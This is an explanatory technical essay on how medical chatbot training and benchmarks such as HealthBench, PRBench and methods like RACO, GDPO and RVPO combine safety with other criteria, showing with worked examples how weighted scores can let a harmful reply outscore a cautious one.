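The preferred reply changes from B to A even though nobody decided that safety matters less. Fixing safety's share of the total weight before adding other objectives prevents this, and so would a safety limit. The paper calls for safety to be a hard constraint. It also argues that including safety in the reward stops a model from pleasing patients with less safe replies, but this is wrong for a weighted sum, where a higher score for pleasing patients can make up for a lower safety score.

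Dilution is still the most likely explanation, and it fits the Grice version's safety lead, which was also small. But the experiments differed in more than the number of criteria, because the team tuned each model's training settings separately. Training on the same six criteria twice, once with a sixth of the weight on safety and once with half, would show whether dilution is the cause.

Even then, a weight does not determine the outcome. In a toy example from He and colleagues, an agent can fish or gather wood. They trained it on weighted sums of the two rewards, using nine different weightings, and found that one reward dominated and the results did not follow the weights.

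The team also ran automatic toxicity checks, which flagged 3 of the six-criteria model's 600 replies and 7 of Mistral's. Such checks look for things like insults, threats and profanity, so Reply A would pass them easily.

### The case against weighted losses

Some researchers argue that weighted training goes wrong whenever objectives conflict, even if the weights are right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that a weighted step can make one objective worse when a different step would improve both.

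If the model's parameters are a position on a map, the gradient for empathy might point 3 units east, and the gradient for safety 1 unit west and 1 unit north. With equal weights, the combined step is 1 unit east and half a unit north. The eastward part lowers safety by 1 and the northward part raises it by only 0.5, so safety gets worse. A step of 1 unit east and 2 units north would have improved both.

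Their method, RACO, keeps the weighted step and adds a correction chosen to help whichever objective is doing worst. For their Qwen and Llama chat models, the correction was 40% as long as the weighted step. In the example, this would change the step to 0.68 east and 0.82 north, which would improve safety slightly and still improve empathy. An unlimited correction can favour an objective that the developer cares little about, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at that objective's weight.

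Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries that had to be both good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. When the two objectives had unequal weights, the older methods generally improved the one with more weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also produced better compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness overall. When harmlessness had most of the weight, however, RACO traded a little harmlessness for a lot more helpfulness, which the developer of a therapy chatbot might not want.

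It is less clear how much of this applies to MODPO. A table in the paper lists MODPO among the methods that do not handle conflicts, but the experiments compared RACO only with two other methods. One trains on a weighted sum of separate DPO losses, so it learns only which reply was safer, while MODPO's margin also reflects how much safer it was. MODPO outperformed that method in earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues.

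The proof that RACO converges also limits the criticism, because it shows that RACO ends where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as ordinary weighted training does. The two methods can follow different paths and stop at different points. But RACO still optimizes a weighted sum, so it would do little about five overlapping criteria that together outweigh safety.

### Simulated patients and six clinicians

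GPT-5 ranked the replies for training and then judged the results. The judging used different patient profiles, but any bias GPT-5 has across its roles would raise the trained models' scores without making them better for patients. Chen and colleagues avoided this in the motivational interviewing study by using unrelated families of models to write, label and judge the replies.

Beikzadeh and colleagues did check GPT-5's judgments against people's. For 100 of the posts, six licensed clinicians compared the six-criteria model's reply with the untrained Mistral's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, by smaller margins on safety and overall preference than on the therapeutic qualities. Larger groups of online participants agreed. This is good evidence that training improved the replies. But the clinicians never saw replies from the empathy-only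 model, so the evidence for the trade-off in the first experiment comes only from GPT-5's judgments.

The results from simulated patients also exaggerated the improvement. In the clinicians' sample, a majority of clinicians favoured one reply overall on 91 posts. They chose the trained model on 64 of these, while GPT-5 chose it on all 91. The paper reports this as 70.3% agreement, slightly above the 65.5% rate at which a single clinician matched the majority of the others. A rule that always picked the trained model would have done equally well. On safety, where GPT-5's choices varied, it matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single clinician.

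Matching the clinicians is an undemanding test, because they hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when one option wins most of the time, and the clinicians could also declare a tie. They still give little reason to treat any one clinician's verdict as the right answer.

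Giving raters more careful instructions might not make them agree much more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. In interviews, each described a consistent approach. One looked first for harm, one considered whether the user would go on to seek help, and one gave most weight to cultural context. The third gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for setting boundaries, because they did not remind the user that an AI had written them.

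Part of that disagreement arises because some psychiatrists rate more strictly than others. Comparisons remove this difference, since a psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 can still say which of two replies is better. The six clinicians still disagreed when making comparisons, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging psychiatrists' ratings may produce a score that matches no psychiatrist's judgment, and they recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement. For the chatbot, that would mean keeping the 50 votes on each post instead of a single winner. This would also let MODPO's margin turn the model away from a warm but unsafe reply.

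## HealthBench and PRBench: experts' rubrics turned into one score

Experts can also set the weights themselves by writing a rubric for each question. OpenAI had physicians do this for HealthBench, a medical test it released in May 2025. In November, the data company Scale AI released *PRBench*, with rubrics written by lawyers and finance experts. Both tests turn each rubric into a weighted sum.

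### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test has to write the next reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a reply should do, and down to −10 if it describes something a reply should avoid. An AI grader then reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. There is no partial credit. The score is

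$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, illustrates this with a woman with diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin, but who is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for explaining how to monitor herself safely, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It deducts 8 for made-up clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A reply that earns all these points with no deductions scores 22 out of 22. If it also included made-up clinical information, it would score 14, or 0.64 of the total.

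A model's overall score is the mean of its scores across all conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1. Negative scores on individual replies still lower the mean. Clipping changes the result only when the mean is negative, and then it hides how far below zero the model scored. This may have happened to GPT-4o, which scored 0.0 in OpenAI's results for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

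Every criterion also belongs to one of five axes, so the points can be added up for each axis separately.

| Axis | Share of criteria | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | Thoroughness |
| Accuracy | 33% | Correct, evidence-based information |
| Context awareness | 16% | Responding to the situation and asking for missing facts |
| Communication quality | 8% | Clear presentation and suitable vocabulary |
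| Instruction following | 4% | Doing what the user asked while putting safety first |

HealthBench spreads safety across its axes instead of scoring it separately, and only the definition of the smallest axis mentions it by name. A wrong dose would normally count against accuracy, a missing warning against completeness, and a failure to ask about pregnancy against context awareness. OpenAI also sorts the conversations into seven themes. The emergency referrals theme, which covers 9.6% of the conversations, is mostly about safety.

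This arrangement avoids automatically counting a wrong dose twice, but it leaves developers without a safety score. If a new model's answers are more thorough but slightly more dangerous, its total score can rise, and none of the five axis scores would measure the danger separately.

### When the harmful answer wins

Suppose a physician writes this rubric for the ibuprofen question. One reply covers everything but adds that the patient can safely take three times the limit on bad days. The other clearly warns about ulcers and blood thinners but doesn't state the limit.

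| Criterion | Points | Full but harmful reply | Cautious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about ulcers and blood thinners | +10 | met | met |
| Gives the daily limit of 1,200 milligrams | +5 | met | not met |
| Explains when back pain needs a doctor | +5 | met | not met |
| Uses plain wording | +3 | met | met |
| Recommends a harmful dose | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | 15/23 = 0.65 | 13/23 = 0.57 |

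The harmful reply wins because its two extra items earn 10 points and the penalty for the overdose is only 8. Raising the penalty to 10, the maximum for a single criterion, would only produce a tie. A physician who thinks an overdose should disqualify a reply can't express this with one criterion. She would have to penalize the same mistake twice or make the other items worth less.

A penalty also lowers the score less when the rubric has more positive points, because only positive points count in the denominator. Here the overdose lowers the score by 0.35. If the physician had written enough other criteria to bring the positive total to 60 points, the same overdose would lower it by 0.13.

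HealthBench's second measure addresses a different kind of compensation, where good replies make up for bad ones. The model answers the same question several times, and only the worst score counts. Suppose a model gives a perfect reply to the ibuprofen question nine times out of ten and the harmful one the tenth time. Its average score is 0.97. Among 16 replies, there is an 81% chance of at least one harmful one, so the expected worst score is 0.72, which is a much better warning of the risk to a single patient. The worst score still can't fall below 0.65 in this case, because the harmful reply is itself scored by adding points and earns that much.

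### Errors that no criterion mentions

The −8 applies only if a physician thought of the overdose when writing the rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often rubrics miss errors like this. OpenAI's o3 answered HealthBench questions, then another model inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

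Most often, the score was the same before and after the error. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. If ties count as half, the original answer beat the damaged one in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors that rubrics detected worst, although the clinicians agreed that these errors mattered.

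A rubric lists expected facts, and there are too many possible wrong numbers to list. Criteria written for a particular question caught more errors than criteria shared by many questions, but only if they named the fact that the error had changed. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each error type, detection improved a lot for some types. For instance, the grader caught 91% of the invented studies, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

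They also tried looking up each claim in an answer with a search engine. On 380 pairs where the rubric had produced a tie, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct.

The inserted errors are artificial, and models don't make them at this rate, so the experiment can't show how many dangerous answers HealthBench misses in practice. But it does show that a high score is weak evidence that a model makes few such errors.

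### Do doctors agree on whether a criterion is met?

OpenAI also had physicians grade some of the replies so that it could compare their judgments with the AI grader's. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these data, which contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians split on whether a reply met the criterion in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering "met" at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

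These judgments all concern 34 criteria that OpenAI calls the consensus criteria, because several physicians had confirmed that they matter. So doctors can agree that a reply should send an emergency patient to hospital and still disagree about whether a particular reply did so clearly enough. They disagreed in 25.8% of cases on emergency referrals and in 30% on seeking missing context, which the ibuprofen question requires.

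Differences in strictness between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from the particular case or from chance. Yes-or-no questions about one criterion seem to remove most of the difference in strictness that affected the three psychiatrists' ratings of mental health advice, but doctors still judge individual replies differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, which test designers could fix. Real medical uncertainty had no effect. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

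OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines the share of real cases a grader finds with the share of its calls that are right, and macro F1 averages this over "met" and "not met". A grader that marked everything "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, found slightly lower agreement for its own graders. They scored 0.67 against the physicians on 52 of the original cases, while the physicians scored 0.73 against each other.

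The best evidence of how this disagreement affects scores comes from the same project, in which two physicians used the same rubrics to grade the same answers to 78 Japanese cases. Their scores for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, more than twice the 0.09 gap between the harmful and cautious replies in the ibuprofen example. HealthBench can still compare models over thousands of conversations, where random differences mostly cancel out, but a single reply's score is far less reliable.

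A change of grader does not cancel out in the same way. The consensus criteria also form a separate test, HealthBench Consensus, with 3,671 conversations. OpenAI reported that its model o1 failed 8% of these criteria. When Inspect Evals ran o1 on 250 of the conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as grader, o1 failed 20%. The smaller sample can't explain a difference that large, so a developer who compares two models' published scores has to check that the same model graded both.

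OpenAI's own figures suggest that HealthBench Consensus no longer distinguishes new models from old ones. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 95.7% in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5% in September 2026. These scores don't show how serious the remaining failures are, which could range from not asking a clarifying question to missing a heart attack.

### HealthBench Professional and the length of answers

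HealthBench covers many questions from the public. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers doctors' own use of chatbots, and released it with a free product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) lists the benchmark's three use cases as consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every example, over three phases.

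According to a Becker's headline, OpenAI's model outscored human physicians on the new test. Unaided physicians had also done badly on the original test, scoring 0.13. When they could improve on answers from the April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49. Length probably explains part of the gap between unaided physicians and the models, since a doctor who writes a patient three sentences can't meet a dozen criteria, however sound her advice is.

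The same problem affects comparisons between models, since a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria even if the extra text is of little use. OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores for length. On a scale from 0 to 100, the adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - c \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $S$ is the ordinary score, $L$ is the length of the answer in characters, and $c$ is a penalty that differs from test to test. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised in late September, gives these results:

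| Test | Penalty $c$ | GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted | GPT-6 Astra, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 60.5 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 33.1 | 36.6 | 34.2 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.4 |

The adjustment can change which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation as Sol, beat Sol on HealthBench by 58.7 to 55.6 before adjustment. But Terra's answers were longer, averaging 2,285 characters to Sol's 1,764, and after adjustment both models scored 57.0. The adjustment also helps explain why GPT-5 scored 67.2 on HealthBench in 2025, ten points above Astra's unadjusted score. If GPT-5's answers averaged about 3,500 characters, the two models would have the same adjusted score. Changes in how OpenAI runs the test could also have contributed.

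The adjustment corrects for the advantage of writing more, regardless of what the extra text contains. A 500-character paragraph about ulcers and blood thinners lowers a HealthBench score by 3 points, the same as 500 characters of padding. The paragraph easily earns back those points if the rubric rewards the warning, as in the example above, but the model scores higher without it if no criterion covers it. The adjustment also doesn't help with wrong doses, since an extra zero adds only one character.

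OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress because it believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences between strong models reflect the grading more than the answers. It also says that gains on the professional version have been much better at predicting gains on its other tests. But when Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into answers, HealthBench Professional was the worst of three medical tests at registering them, with results close to chance. They counted about two criteria per question on it, compared with eleven on HealthBench. HealthBench Professional may well rank models correctly on overall quality, then, but be poor at detecting an error such as a dangerous dose.

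### PRBench: the same formula in law and finance

For PRBench, Scale AI recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 500 questions about law and 600 about finance, based on their own work or on what clients ask them. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to 10.

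The experts weighted each criterion by first assigning it to one of six levels of importance and then picking a number within that level's range. "Critically important" (8 to 10 points) is for items an answer needs in order to be adequate. "Critically detrimental" (−8 to −10) is for severe errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. Scale AI introduced the levels to make the weights more consistent, and they also make it clearer what an expert meant by a weight such as −8.

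PRBench's criteria fall into eight categories for law and seven for finance. Both fields share practical utility, handling uncertainty, supplemental insight and instruction following. Law adds legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, procedural correctness, and risk and ethical disclosure. Finance adds financial accuracy, transparency of the reasoning, and risk and regulatory disclosure. Transparency is closest to professionalism. The legal risk category includes avoiding unsafe advice, so PRBench comes closer than HealthBench to measuring safety separately.

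Among the models tested in late 2025, GPT-5 led on legal accuracy, but Grok 4 Fast was far ahead on risk and ethical disclosure. A client who saw only the overall scores, which GPT-5 models led with about 0.5, would miss this difference.

PRBench's experts agreed with one another more than HealthBench's physicians did. When two of the experts graded the same answers to 101 tasks, their macro F1 was 0.81, and the AI grader o4-mini reached 0.80 against them. The higher agreement probably has more to do with the criteria than with the professions. PRBench's criteria were meant to be objective and to cover only one point each, such as whether the answer cites a particular court decision. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria apply to many conversations and mostly require a judgment about quality.

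Scale AI also asked experts who hadn't written the tasks to check whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This is a good test of the individual criteria, but it doesn't establish that the weights are right or that nothing important is missing.

PRBench treats harmful errors much as HealthBench does. Scale AI presents the negative weights as a way to penalize harmful content, but PRBench uses HealthBench's formula, so points earned on other criteria can offset a critically detrimental error. Its long rubrics make this easier. In a published example, a bank wants to keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. The rubric's 17 criteria are all positive and total 124 points, so an answer that met them all but also gave advice that would ruin the bank would score 1. If the expert had included a −10 criterion for such advice,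 the answer would still score 114 out of 124, or 0.92.

Negative points don't always indicate harm. In a sample case about a man charged with recording a police officer, an answer loses points for bringing up generic defences such as the right to a speedy trial, which is unhelpful but not dangerous. The sum of a model's penalties therefore doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

*PRBench* proposes a second formula for comparing categories, because for some questions a category contains only negative criteria, which would make the usual denominator zero. The formula shifts every score so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the ibuprofen example, the harmful reply would get 23/31, or 0.74, and the cautious one 21/31, or 0.68. The formula never changes the order of answers to the same question, so it does not address compensation. The six levels would be more useful for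 that, because a developer could use them to set a safety limit that excludes any answer with a critically detrimental error, provided that the experts reserved that label for errors that really cause harm.

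## Training medical models on rubrics: the average against the weakest criterion

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it, with the grader's score as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B this way, using GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions with 16 answers per question. They left open how training should combine the criteria, and researchers at NVIDIA, Apple and the Chinese company Meituan have since proposed different methods.

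### One total or one overall grade

Few medical questions come with a rubric, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write one for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For training, they replaced these labels with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively, so an answer meets a pitfall item by avoiding the mistake. The reward is the sum of the weights of the items an answer meets, divided by the sum of all the weights.

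One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important items, one optional item and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

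Suppose one answer recommends 600 instead of the safe dose of 150 but meets every other item. It scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Another answer only recommends 150 and explains why a full correction would be risky. It meets one essential item, one important item and the pitfall item, and scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. The instructions given to GPT-4o defined an essential item as one without which the answer is invalid, but the weighted sum deducts less than a fifth of the total for missing the safe dose.

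Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. A grader that recognizes the danger can then give the first answer a 2, but it doesn't have to. The instructions only require it to consider all the items together and to mark down answers that violate several of them. The developer can't see how much the dose affected the grade, so the trade-off is again implicit, as it was in the rankings by Zhongjing's doctors.

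The single grade worked best overall. Models trained on it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained on 1-to-10 grades given without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret. A generic four-item rubric, with criteria such as correct and concise information, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In another experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 of its other questions:

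| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics when the AI had a good answer to work from. This makes it practical to write rubrics for many more questions, but someone still has to supply the good answers.

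The weights seem to have mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because an AI is bad at predicting which mistakes a model will make. HealthBench may also have missed an effect, since Farrow and colleagues found that it often fails to register serious errors. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers and the test answers, which would hide any bias in its grading.

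### Several rewards in GRPO

When a rubric produces separate scores, GRPO's usual recipe is to add them up for each answer and then compare the totals within the group. If answer $j$ has scores $r_{1j}, \dots, r_{nj}$, with any weights already included, then

$$R_j = r_{1j} + \dots + r_{nj}, \qquad A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the answers to the same question. The advantage $A_j$ sets how strongly training reinforces the answer, or discourages it if $A_j$ is negative.

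Adding scores together causes trouble if they have different scales. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards, one of which varies much more than the others. That reward accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, so it largely determines which answers are above average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total doesn't help, because it rescales all the differences by the same factor.

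Rescaling each criterion to the same range would fix that, but not the second problem, that very different answers can have the same total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also shows that GRPO can give answers the same advantages even when their totals differ. Suppose two answers are graded on two pass-or-fail criteria, and the first answer fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case, although the second answer is much better when it passes both.

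### GDPO: standardize first, then add

NVIDIA's method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardizes the scores before adding them rather than after. For each criterion, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of criteria. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also uses each reward's variance to even out the rewards' influence.

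In the two-answer example, passing one criterion still gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 before the final rescaling, but passing both now gives −1.41 and 1.41.

With more answers, GDPO also gives more credit for passing a criterion that few others pass. Suppose four answers to the ibuprofen question have two criteria, a warning about ulcers and blood thinners, and plain wording:

| Answer | Warning | Plain wording | GRPO | GDPO |
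|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the warning, but in jargon | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Plain, no warning (two answers) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO reinforces the first three answers equally. GDPO reinforces the one with the warning more strongly, but only because the warning is rarer than plain wording in this group. If three answers had the warning and only one had plain wording, GDPO could reinforce the plainly worded answer more strongly.

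GDPO doesn't remove every tie. If two equally weighted criteria have raw scores that add up to the same number for every answer, their standardized scores are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The conference summary of *GDPO* describes the problem with GRPO as treating an accurate but wordy response and a brief but wrong one as equally good. In a group of just those two, GDPO also treats them as equal, because each passes the criterion the other fails. The paper claims that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages for a group of three answers whose totals are all 1, but with two equally weighted criteria those scores cancel too.

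Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but not on medicine. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 81% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76%. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On AIME, a difficult competition, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points on three models and produced fewer answers over the limit. Both methods shortened answers at the expense of accuracy, however, and even with GDPO all three models were slightly or considerably less accurate than before training.

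Other teams found smaller benefits. In Hu and colleagues' programming tests, GRPO and GDPO performed about equally on three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model for helpfulness and safety. GDPO scored 5.17 for helpfulness and 6.44 for safety, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 for GRPO. The safety difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. In mathematics, GDPO was 1.4 points less accurate than GRPO, and its answers were about 11% shorter. Fang and colleagues' own method computes a separate gradient for each objective and adjusts the two before combining them. It scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for safety, which suggests that standardizing the scores solves only part of the problem.

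Standardizing also cancels any weights a developer has put on the raw scores. Doubling every safety score also doubles the standard deviation, so the standardized scores stay the same. Developers therefore have to apply weights after standardizing, and even then the weights may have little effect when one criterion is much easier to meet than another. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on length, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to a quarter.

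Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. When brevity counted only if the answer was correct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% without that condition and 55.4% before training. But the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A medical developer could similarly give credit for plain wording only when the essential warnings are present. This would work much like a safety limit, except that an answer without the warnings could still earn points on other criteria.

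### RVPO: a soft minimum

GDPO still adds the standardized scores, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. For example, two answers might have standardized scores of (1, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 0) for accuracy, professionalism and safety. Both sets of scores sum to 0, so GDPO reinforces the two answers equally, even though the first is well below the rest of its group on safety.

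Apple's Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO) replaces the average with a soft minimum. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, define it for an answer with standardized scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ as

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

The exponential makes low scores count far more than high ones, and the logarithm brings the result back to the original scale. For (1, 1, −2) with $k = 1$, the three exponentials are 0.37, 0.37 and 7.39. Their average is 2.71, and the logarithm of that is just under 1. Changing the sign gives the answer a combined score of about −1.00. An answer with three zeros gets 0, so training now rewards it more.

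The coefficient $k$ sets how strict the rule is:

| $k$ | Combined score for (1, 1, −2) |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (the average) | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.45 |
| 5 | −1.78 |
| Infinite (the strict minimum) | −2 |

At $k = 1$, a small improvement in safety raises this answer's combined score about 20 times as much as an equal improvement in accuracy or professionalism. When $k$ is small, the soft minimum is roughly the average minus $k/2$ times the variance of the scores, so an answer with uneven scores loses points. The method gets its name from this approximation.

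The scores are standardized, however, so the lowest score marks the criterion on which an answer is furthest behind its group. This need not be the criterion the model is worst at. Suppose 15 of 16 answers include the warning about ulcers. The one without it has a standardized score of −3.75 for that criterion. If only one answer includes the warning, that one gets 3.75 and each of the other 15 gets only −0.25. Here is what the average and the soft minimum do with the exceptional answer in each group, if it scores 0 on two other criteria:

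| Answer | Average | Soft minimum, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The only one without the warning | −1.25 | −2.70 |
| The only one with the warning | 1.25 | 0.39 |

The soft minimum more than doubles the penalty for leaving out what the other answers include, and cuts the credit for a rare success by two thirds. If no answer includes the warning, every answer scores 0 on that criterion, and neither rule trains the model to include it. RVPO should therefore be better at preserving good behavior the model already shows than at teaching it new behavior.

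### What RVPO gained on HealthBench

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the medical questions and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each question had between 5 and 17 criteria. They trained for 300 steps, tested the model every 50 steps, and reported both the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and the last one. These are the average HealthBench scores over five training runs of the largest model:

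| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| GRPO with a single overall grade | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |

RVPO's main advantage is that its score fell by only 15% between the best checkpoint and the last, compared with 41% for the single grade and 80% for GDPO. This fits the calculation above, since the soft minimum heavily penalizes an answer for missing a criterion that the other answers still meet.

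At the best checkpoint, RVPO led the single grade by only 0.012. A developer who tests regularly and stops training in time might reasonably choose the single grade, which needs one verdict per answer instead of up to 17. But picking the best of six checkpoints by their HealthBench scores inflates every method's result, because chance partly determines which checkpoint scores highest.

RVPO's lead over GDPO has held up. In May 2026, Montero and colleagues reported 0.261 for RVPO and 0.215 for GDPO (p < 0.001). If those figures came from one run per method, as the paper's other early results did, the p-value could not show whether the gap would recur in a second run. The October revision added the five runs, and the gap went from 0.046 to 0.047.

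How much individual runs can differ is clearer from the early experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, which tried each setting of $k$ once:

| $k$ | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GDPO) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| Rising from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
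| Infinite (strict minimum) | 0.191 | 0.000 |

The final score was 0.204 when $k$ started at 0.5 and zero when it started at 1. The scores of 0.000 may even be negative averages that HealthBench clipped to zero. Either the method is extremely sensitive to $k$ or chance differences between runs are large, and one run per setting isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. In either case, a lead of 0.012 is too small to rely on, while the gaps at the final checkpoint are more convincing.

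Montero and colleagues chose the schedule from 0.5 to 2 because the model trained with it kept its HealthBench score to the end of training. They then used it unchanged on the other two model sizes, so the results for the 14-billion-parameter model are the fairer test.

GDPO may also have been a weaker baseline than necessary. In the main comparison, its standardizing step canceled the rubric weights, so optional items counted as much as essential ones. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after that step, GDPO scored 0.213 at both the best and the final checkpoint, slightly above RVPO's final 0.204. This too was a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. If the result held over five runs, much of RVPO's advantage might come from making up for the missing weights. Adding weights to RVPO in the same way lowered its final score to 0.078.

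On HealthBench's separate axes, RVPO's models did better on communication than on completeness. One would expect this from a rule that mainly protects what most answers already do. A small model can usually write clearly, but a complete answer may need a fact that only one of its 16 attempts contains, such as a warning for a patient with an ulcer, and the soft minimum gives little credit for including it.

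### A criterion that the grader gets wrong

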